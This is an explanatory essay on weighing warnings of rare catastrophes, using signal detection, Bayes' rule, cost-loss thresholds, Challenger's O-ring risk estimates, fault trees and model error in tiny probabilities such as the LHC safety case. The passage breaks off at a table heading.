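# Judging warnings of unlikely catastrophes

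## What does it mean to give a warning too much or too little weight?

A warning is a claim that a harmful event may occur, made to someone who could act on it. Intelligence services warn of attacks, weather offices warn of storms, epidemiologists warn of new viruses, and engineers warn of weak points in a reactor. Some artificial intelligence researchers now warn of catastrophes the technology could cause. The hardest warnings to judge concern events that are improbable but would be disastrous. Most such warnings come to nothing, so dismissing them nearly always looks sensible, until one comes true and does more harm than all the precautions would have.

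Proctor (2024), writing at the US National Intelligence University, found little consensus among American intelligence agencies on how to define "warning". Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, offers a usable definition of strategic warning, in which analysts perceive in time that a threat has changed and communicate this effectively to the officials who must decide how ready to be. By this definition, an analyst who sees the danger but fails to get the message across has not given a warning.

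A warning gets too little weight when it influences belief or action less than its evidence and the stakes justify, and too much when it influences them more. According to Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, the two mistakes can be equally harmful, and nobody knows which is more common. Scholars of intelligence have mostly studied disasters that someone failed to act on. Meyer worries that this leads to one-sided advice that always favors more warnings and earlier action, until there are more warnings than anyone can respond to.

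### Four outcomes and one trade-off

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar, gives a simple way to sort cases by whether the event occurred and whether anyone raised the alarm. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applies it to intelligence analysis.

| | The event occurs | No event occurs |
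|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

Evidence varies in strength, but an alarm is either raised or not, so someone has to choose how strong the evidence must be before raising it. A lower threshold catches more real events, but it also produces more false alarms, because weak evidence can appear even when nothing is wrong.

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 periods of tension between two states ends in an attack. An informant warns in 80% of the periods in which an attack is coming (his hit rate) and in 5% of those in which none is (his false alarm rate). Now suppose he becomes stricter or more lenient about when to warn, but no better or worse at telling the two situations apart. The table shows the results over 100,000 such periods, 100 of which end in an attack. It relates hits to false alarms using a simple curve from Stephenson (2025), *The Economic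 Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

| When the informant warns | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 43 | 57 | 999 | about 4% |
| As described above | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | about 1.6% |
| On weak evidence too | 95 | 5 | 19,980 | about 0.5% |

Misses fall from 57 to 5, and false alarms rise twentyfold. The informant judges equally well in every row. The rows differ only in how much he fears one error compared with the other. He could reduce both errors at once only with better evidence or a better reading of it.

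The increase in false alarms that comes with detecting more real events varies by subject. Glahn (2005) discusses a study by Brooks of American tornado warnings, which suggested that forecasters changed their threshold during the 1990s and so detected more tornadoes with only a small increase in false alarms.

Thresholds also move after painful mistakes. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet over the Persian Gulf but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the Stark's miss probably made commanders more willing to risk a false alarm. That is plausible, but two incidents cannot establish it. His stronger evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people shift their thresholds when the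 consequences of a miss or a false alarm change.

### From a warning to a probability

The informant has just warned. How likely is an attack?

It is tempting to answer 80%, because he warns in 80% of true cases. But the official who hears him does not yet know whether this is a true case. The middle row of the table has the answer: of 5,075 warnings, 80 precede an attack, which is about 1.6%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, reaches the same figure directly:

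P(attack, given a warning) = (0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

The 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, which is how often an event of this kind occurs, before anyone considers the particular warning. The warning's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Here that is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. The rule multiplies the initial odds of an attack, 1 to 999, by this ratio, giving odds of 16 to 999.

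So the warning is strong evidence, but the attack remains very unlikely. Someone who jumps to 80% has given the warning far too much weight. Someone who stays at 1 in 1,000 because 98 in 100 of these warnings are false has given it too little, since an attack is now about sixteen times as likely as before. The informant's silence would also be evidence, lowering the chance of an attack to roughly 1 in 4,700.

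Even a good source can produce low figures like these. McClelland works through a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else, in a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Among 1,000 employees, 68 are flagged and only 19 of those (28%) are users, even though the test is much better than most physicians' diagnoses. When an event is rare, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

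The base rate deserves as much scrutiny as the source. An analyst takes it from a reference class, the set of past cases she regards as comparable, and she usually has several to choose from. If she counts only periods of tension in which one side mobilised its troops, she might find that 1 in 50 ended in an attack. The same warning then brings the probability to about 25%. (If the informant is merely reporting the mobilisation, she will count one piece of evidence twice.) Two careful people can therefore hear the same warning, trust the source equally, and reach very different probabilities.

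### From a probability to a decision

Whether a probability of 1.6% is low enough to ignore depends on what protection costs. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces the usual way of deciding this to Ångström in 1922.

Let protection cost C, and let it prevent a loss L that would otherwise follow if the event occurred. Anyone who protects pays C whatever happens. Anyone who does not protect pays L with probability p, an average of p × L. Protection is the cheaper course when C is less than p × L, which is to say when

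p > C/L

Protection is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1%. After the informant's warning, the probability is about 2%, so the official should protect, even though no attack will follow about 98 in 100 such warnings.

Over the 100,000 periods, a state that never protects suffers 100 attacks and loses 10,000C. One that protects permanently spends 100,000C. One that protects whenever the informant warns spends 5,075C on alerts and loses 2,000C in the 20 attacks he misses, for a total of 7,075C. Stephenson shows that, in general, acting on a series of warnings beats never acting when their likelihood ratio exceeds C/(L − C) multiplied by the odds against the event. Here that product is about 10, and the informant's ratio is 16.

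The other two rows of the table show how the total cost depends on how much evidence the informant needs before he warns. If he warns on weak evidence too, acting on all his warnings costs about 20,600C, twice as much as ignoring him. If he warns only on strong evidence, the total drops to about 6,700C, less than the original 7,075C. The middle row has 4,033 more warnings than this but catches only 37 more attacks, a rate of 0.9%, just under the threshold. An official who learned how strong the evidence was along with each warning could act on the better warnings and ignore the rest.

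This arithmetic needs adjusting for real decisions. If protection works only in part, L should be the loss it prevents. C should include the value of whatever else the money and attention could have achieved. Davis stresses how much harm can result from guarding against one threat while neglecting another that does occur. People may also comply less with warnings as false alarms accumulate. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be higher than C/L.

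Rarity is a more serious difficulty. If attacks came in only 1 of 10,000 periods, the same warning would raise the probability to just 0.16%, and ignoring it would lead to a smaller loss on average. Stephenson shows that, as the probability of an event approaches zero, warnings reduce the average loss only if the false alarm rate also approaches zero. His result assumes that the loss has an upper limit. It also concerns averages, while a user may care more about avoiding ruin. In his example of freezing days, the average loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, but the loss in the very bad months is lowest at 23%. Someone who could not survive the worst case has reason to accept many more false alarms. The calculation also requires an agreed value of p, which people seldom have for the rarest disasters.

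### Belief, report and response

Turning evidence into a precaution involves at least an analyst and a decision-maker. A warning can get too much or too little weight at three points: in what the analyst believes, in what she reports, and in what the decision-maker does. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) similarly divides the warning process into analysis, communication and the receptivity of decision-makers.

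An analyst believes a warning too much or too little when the probability she assigns does not follow from her evidence, as with the people who answered 80% or stayed at 0.1%. She can also misjudge the size of the harm. Meyer writes that the World Health Organization correctly assessed how far swine flu would spread in the 2009 outbreak, but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Many countries over-reacted.

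An analyst can hold a sound belief about a threat and still report it badly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the choice between alerting a superior and waiting to learn more as a separate decision. That decision depends on the analyst's updated probability, the consequences of both kinds of error, how long a response would take and what she thinks her superior wants. The risk of blame also matters. Davis describes analysts being blamed for failing to warn if they are too cautious and for crying wolf if they are too aggressive.

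Vague language lets them avoid both charges. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the most formal judgements of the American intelligence agencies. These documents include a standard page explaining a scale of probability words, but he found that they seldom used those words and much more often used words like "could". An analyst who believes the chance of an attack is 1.6% and writes that one "could" occur has said nothing false, but her reader may take this to mean one chance in ten thousand or one in three.

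An official can respond badly to a warning even when he is given the right probability. If he waits until an attack is more likely than not, he is using a threshold of 50% when the costs put it at 1%. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a widespread belief in the US Department of Defense that intelligence will give clear and infallible warning of a war. In one meeting, military planners argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant without reaching an answer. An official gives a warning too much weight if he spends 5% of the possible loss on protection against a 1.6% chance of that loss. Doing nothing is not always a failure. *Born to Warn*, an essay from the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI), argues that a warning also succeeds if the decision-maker understands it and deliberately chooses not to act.

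It matters which of the three went wrong, because the remedies differ. Ikani points out that if analysts detected a threat and passed it on properly, but leaders ignored it, calling the whole process a failure invites reform of the wrong part. People can also blame leaders too readily. Meyer also led a research project on warnings of violent conflict, and King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes the suspicion behind the project that the literature may exaggerate how good the ignored warnings were.

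### What a single outcome can show

Ikani quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who said that people may be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones." Even when the informant, the analyst and the official have all done their jobs properly, about 98 times in 100 the official will act on the informant's warning and there will be no attack. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't show that he overreacted, though critics will say he did. If he declines to act on a much weaker warning, at 0.5%, and the attack does come, the result is terrible, but his decision was still correct on the costs assumed here.

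One outcome cannot refute a probability unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. A general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. Over many forecasts, we can test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 5% of the events they give a 5% chance will happen.

Such tests have found faults that no single answer could have exposed. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 national security officials, most of them at military colleges, judged whether statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, so they measure intuition rather than finished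 intelligence work.

The test needs many cases when the probabilities are small. If fifty independent warnings are each correctly given a 1.6% probability, there is still a 45% chance that none will come true. Protective measures also distort the record, since an attacker who sees the defenders mobilise may call off the attack, and the warning that saved them is then counted as a false alarm. Correct decisions not to warn leave little record. McClelland observes that the public judges American intelligence in this century largely on two errors, the missed attacks of September 2001 and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and gives it no credit for all the countries it rightly did not accuse.

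A fair reviewer therefore has to consider what people could have known at the time. Meyer calls a mistake a failure only if people could have avoided it with the knowledge and means then available, and he warns that hindsight makes the signs look plainer than they were. Davis reports a more practical standard, which an American working group on intelligence reform proposed in 1996. The group proposed asking whether the country had been at an appropriate level of readiness, rather than whether the attack came as a surprise.

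## How is a probability calculated for an event that has rarely or never happened?

The official in the earlier example could work out what the informant's warning meant because he knew that 1 in 1,000 periods of tension ended in an attack. For many disasters, nobody has such a figure. The American space shuttle is a good case for comparing ways to estimate one, because people made very different estimates of its chance of failure before it failed, and it then flew often enough to show which were reasonable.

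By January 1986, NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. On the 25th launch, Challenger broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, where the seals let hot gas escape.

### Counting

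Dividing failures by flights gave a failure rate of zero before Challenger, and nobody should believe that a rocket cannot fail. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. It treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, then updates on the record by Bayes' rule. After n flights with f failures, the probability that the next flight fails is

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

With no failures in 24 flights, the rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of failure, or about 3.8%. With so few flights, the starting assumption matters a good deal. Before the first flight, the rule gives a 50% chance of failure, which no engineer believed. A common alternative, which puts more initial weight on failure rates near 0 and near 100%, gives 1 in 50 after the same 24 flights. After thousands of flights, the two estimates would barely differ.

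The "rule of three" gives an upper bound instead of a best estimate. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 12%, so a statistician would say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below 12%. The rule approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of flights.

A clean record of 24 flights is therefore consistent with a failure rate of one in ten, and also with one in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so the record favours the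 managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. NASA would have needed some 300,000 safe flights in a row to establish that figure by counting.

One loss is far more informative than a run of safe flights. A loss on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 safe ones, was nearly 800 times as probable under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight as under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 missions and two losses, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in 135 missions is about 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'.

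### Choosing what to count

The shuttle had flown 24 times, but solid-fuel rockets had flown thousands of times. According to Feynman, the range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights with 121 failures, about 1 in 25. That count included the first flights of new designs, when many faults are discovered. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought great care in selecting parts and inspecting them might bring it just below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

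Other estimates were much lower. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that the J. H. Wiggins Company, in a study for NASA, found that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically. The committee overseeing the contract objected that some of those motors were 10 to 20 years old. It decided to assume a failure risk of 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster, and then also to consider 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made for carrying crews. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per flight was about double the risk per booster.

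| What the estimate rests on | Chance that one booster fails | Chance that either fails on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| All solid-fuel rockets | 1 in 25 | about 1 in 13 |
| Mature designs only | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 25 |
| Mature designs, with special care | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50 |
| The committee's first judgement | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| The committee's second judgement | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |

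Each step down the table has a sensible reason. The shuttle's boosters, for example, probably were better than old missiles. But such reasons don't show how much lower the failure rate was, and by the fourth row there are no flights left to count. In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems re-examined the question for the Air Force, called the committee's numbers arbitrary, and returned to a figure of about 1 in 100.

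The final record is weaker evidence about the boosters than about the shuttle as a whole, because a booster destroyed only one shuttle in 135 flights and NASA redesigned the joint afterwards. A constant risk of 1 in 50 per flight would have given about a one-in-four chance of at most one loss, and a risk of 1 in 500 would have given about the same chance of at least one. The 1 in 5,000 figure fits the record less well, because it implies less than a 3% chance of any booster loss.

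NASA's managers rejected the comparison with other rockets because those carried no crew. In March 1986, weeks after the Challenger accident, chief engineer Milton Silveira told a congressional committee that the real risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective." A design objective is the level of risk engineers aim for, and isn't calculated from how often similar rockets have failed. The agency's 1985 safety analysis had put a fracture of the booster casing or its joints in a category that corresponded, in a separate table, to a probability of 1 in 100,000.

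The engineers also disagreed about the risk of failure in the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines. Feynman heard estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. His own estimate shows how to account for a machine that is improving. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and 3 times in the second. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission needs about 500 seconds of firing, so that is one failure per 500 missions for each engine, not counting known faults that had not been fixed.

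### Building a failure out of its parts

A system that has never failed may have parts that fail often. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe how a fault tree uses the probabilities of such smaller failures to calculate the probability of a disaster. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. She multiplies their probabilities if several things must all go wrong, and adds them if any one is enough, which is accurate as long as they are small. An event tree starts with a first mishap and works forward through the safeguards that might stop it, with a probability at each branch. Studies of reactor safety rely heavily on both methods.

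Multiplication is the dangerous part. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is sufficient, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, a power cut or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The shared cause alone stops both pumps with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Adding the independent double failures (0.00095 × 0.00095) brings the total to about 0.000051, or roughly 1 in 20,000, which is about fifty times the first answer. With a third pump, a calculation that assumed independent failures would give one in a billion, but if the shared cause stops all three, the actual probability stays close to 1 in 20,000.

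A backup can also be broken before anyone needs it. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written in 1988 for NASA, works through a backup that crews check only every third flight. It has a 1% chance of being already out of order and, if it is in order, a 5% chance of failing in use. The chance that it does not help is therefore

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 5.95%

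In the same illustration, a part with this backup is about sixty times as likely to destroy the shuttle as another part with no backup, because the second part rarely fails and rarely does fatal damage when it fails. NASA's list of critical items recorded whether a part had a backup but gave no probabilities, so it could not have shown this difference in risk.

Part of the reason for that omission was an earlier calculation. During the Apollo programme, General Electric put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared how the public would react to the number and ended the work, a former official told IEEE Spectrum. Apollo landed on six of its seven attempts. Design changes after the study may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. NASA then relied on engineering judgement, and so never collected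 much of the data that a better calculation would have needed. It returned to the method after the loss of Challenger, which gave analysts a failure to learn from. A 1988 study for the agency put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two.

Analysts who use trees can still disagree about the inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which resemble fault trees but let the probability of each failure depend on the state of other parts. The analyst must then supply the extra probabilities.

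### Precursors and the O-rings

A precursor is a lesser failure or near miss that provides evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth with probability 0.004 a year. As Beard and colleagues point out, a century of records will then most likely contain no impact, so counting impacts would not help to estimate the probability. Near passes are much more common. If asteroids arrived at random and gravity did not bend their paths, a hundred would pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that struck. An astronomer who counted 40 such passes in a century could divide by 100 to estimate 0.4 impacts a century, or 0.004 a year, even if none had been recorded.

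That works because geometry relates the number of near misses to the number of hits. The shuttle had many accident precursors, but nobody knew how often they would lead to an accident.

Each shuttle's boosters had six field joints, where crews assembled the rocket segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint, a primary and a secondary, kept the hot gas in. When engineers took apart the boosters after a flight, they sometimes found that gas had eroded a ring or blown past it, which the design did not allow for. Officials came to treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed, and officials called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not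 supposed to crack at all.

In April 1985, one primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, though the analysis had predicted a maximum of 0.090. Gas then damaged the secondary ring. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying, but waived it for Challenger's flight and each of the six before it. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his management in writing that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. He called it a "jump ball", or a toss-up, whether the secondary ring would hold.

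The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, just below freezing. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had damaged the most O-rings. On the evening of 27 January, NASA and Thiokol staff spent three hours on a conference call discussing whether cold affected the rings. According to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, excerpted in Cherry's *Challenger*, they considered a plot of the seven flights with damaged field joints, which showed no visible trend across temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The plot left out the flights with no damage because people thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature.

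The Rogers Commission found O-ring damage on all four shuttle flights before Challenger that launched at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them, so three of nineteen is a fairer count. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. The Commission wrote that managers had compared only the damaged flights, though engineers often get the blame for leaving out the rest. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its management reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the objections.

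Using only data from before the Challenger accident, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had postponed the launch until it was 60°F. The National Academies appendix shows a similar calculation step by step for a single joint at 31°F.

| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | 95% | A curve relating erosion to temperature on 23 flights |
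| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 29% | 7 of 24 cases |
| Gas erodes the secondary ring | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring fails | Unknown | 0 of 2 cases |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives 7.9%. Nobody had seen the fourth step happen. Laplace's rule, applied to two cases without a failure, gives it a probability of 1 in 4, the value the appendix also uses as an example. Each joint then has about a 2% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the six fails is about 11%. Using Boisjoly's coin toss (1 in 2) for the fourth step instead raises that chance to about 22%.

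These numbers are rough. The erosion curve is extrapolated 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and the 90% interval for the first step is 50% to nearly 100%. If the last step has a 1 in 4 chance, the interval for the whole flight is about 1% to 12%, so the 11% is near the top. As with the two pumps, the joints are also not independent, because cold stiffens every ring on the shuttle, including the secondaries. NASA had officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup in this joint, but Thiokol and Marshall kept relying on it.

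Both calculations came after the accident, when everyone knew which part to study. In 1985 an analyst would have had dozens of weak parts to consider. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most disasters, because Boisjoly had already named the field joint as the first priority and Thiokol had a task force working on the seals.

Even a rough estimate could have settled the decision. By the 13% and 2% estimates, waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. IEEE Spectrum valued the lost vehicle at $3 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, it was worth spending up to $330 million on a delay to protect the vehicle, and more to protect the seven people aboard.

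The second shuttle loss also had precursors. Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing at launch and breached the heat protection. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights that landed safely. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a risk analysis of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that began in 1988, after astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office raised concerns about them.

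### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some dangers vary widely in size. Most epidemics are small, and most floods do little harm. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that dike builders and insurers use, estimates how often very large events happen from how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger.

The analyst picks a high threshold, ignores everything below it, and counts how often events cross it. Then she fits a curve to how far they overshoot. For a wide range of processes, overshoots above a high enough threshold follow a single family of curves:

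P(overshoot greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the curve falls slowly and enormous events remain possible. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential and the curve falls very fast. If it is negative, there is a largest possible event. Multiplying this probability by the yearly rate of crossings gives the yearly rate of events above any chosen size.

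The shape, ξ, can matter more than everything else. Suppose epidemics killing more than 10,000 people come once in 10 years on average, and those killing more than 100,000 once in 100 years. If ξ is 1, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic ten times rarer, so we should expect one that kills more than 10 million once in 10,000 years. If ξ is zero, we shouldn't expect one in the lifetime of the universe. Both curves match the two known rates exactly, and the analyst lacks the records of very large epidemics that could show which is right.

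Researchers assume different curves. Beard and colleagues list studies that assume slowly falling curves for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, and one that assumes an exponential curve for deaths from influenza pandemics. One researcher, Love, compared his estimate for a repeat of the great solar storm of 1859 with someone else's, and concluded that its probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely."

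The method also assumes that future events will come from the same process as past ones. If a dam is built upstream, a century of flood records becomes a poor guide to next year's floods. Air travel, megacities and factory farming may have raised the risk of pandemics above its historical level, although laboratories have generally become safer. Comparing the earlier and later halves of a record, as Feynman did with the engines, can reveal a change that has already begun, but not one that has yet to start, such as the first pathogen that somebody designs to spread.

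### When the event has never happened

Estimating a probability by counting past events requires many trials that resemble the next one. If the event has never occurred, counting can still give an upper limit on its probability, but the limit is useful only when there have been many trials. A record of 24 flights, for example, ruled out very little. Counting can't give even an upper limit for events that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it, whatever the true risk. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

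The other three methods can work even when no catastrophe has happened, but each has its own condition. A tree needs evidence about every step and about which failures share a cause. Precursors need a known link between the near miss and the disaster, and extreme value theory needs smaller events that come from the same process. The Challenger calculation met these conditions for three of its four steps but relied on a guess for the last.

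If even the steps leading to the event are new, the estimate has to rely on the judgement of people who know the subject. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed on the probability of existential hazards relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence.

An honest calculation for an unprecedented event usually gives a wide range. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Rowe and Beard think officials should pay such a risk more attention than a risk known to be small, because the evidence cannot rule out a 7% chance each year. Officials may instead take the wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything and set the risk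 aside.

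## When can a very small calculated probability be trusted?

Some calculations give a single probability so small that the danger hardly seems worth discussing. Physicists, for example, have put the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth at less than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

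### Allowing for a flawed argument

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "if", so P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

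P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total probability of the disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from model error, the possibility that the argument or model behind the calculation is wrong. If the report had put the probability at one in a trillion, or had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be about one in a million.

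The same correction would change a calculated probability of 10% only to 9.99%. An unknown mistake could just as easily have made a 10% risk look too high as too low. But one in a billion is so close to zero that nearly any other value would be higher.

Error rates in science and medicine are a loose guide to how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, but many flaws would not change a paper's conclusion.

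A calculation can go wrong in its arithmetic, its model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

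Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. They also say their reasoning would not forbid harmless acts, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it would end the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to.

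### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The physicists replied that collisions like the LHC's had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

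This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two protons colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case. For uncharged ones, they pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers still see them. The physicists also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly, although nobody had directly observed this. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

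Ord and colleagues think this is a much better case than a single calculation, because the later arguments still apply if the earlier ones fail. Even if black holes do not evaporate, the survival of stars suggests that they are harmless. But arguments can share a weakness. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that arguments from astronomical evidence also use physical theory, so an error in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument.

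The safety argument for an earlier collider was flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven, physicists worried that it might make "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into strangelets. One group used astronomical evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the group had overlooked the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival weak evidence of safety. Correcting for this, however, lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year.

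The chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument, P(X | not A), is hard to estimate. Even if the argument for the LHC's safety is flawed, several other conditions would have to hold for the collider to destroy the Earth. Space would probably need extra dimensions, because standard gravity is too weak to form black holes at the LHC's energies. The black holes would also have to be stable and grow quickly, and there would have to be some other reason why the dense stars survive. A physicist could give each of these conditions a low probability and multiply, but that calculation might be flawed too.

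Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths, calculated as the probability of disaster times 6.5 billion people, the population they used. They assume a very low chance, 1 in 10,000, that the safety argument is flawed. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 in 10,000 and varies the chance of disaster given a flaw.

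| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance from flaws | Expected deaths |
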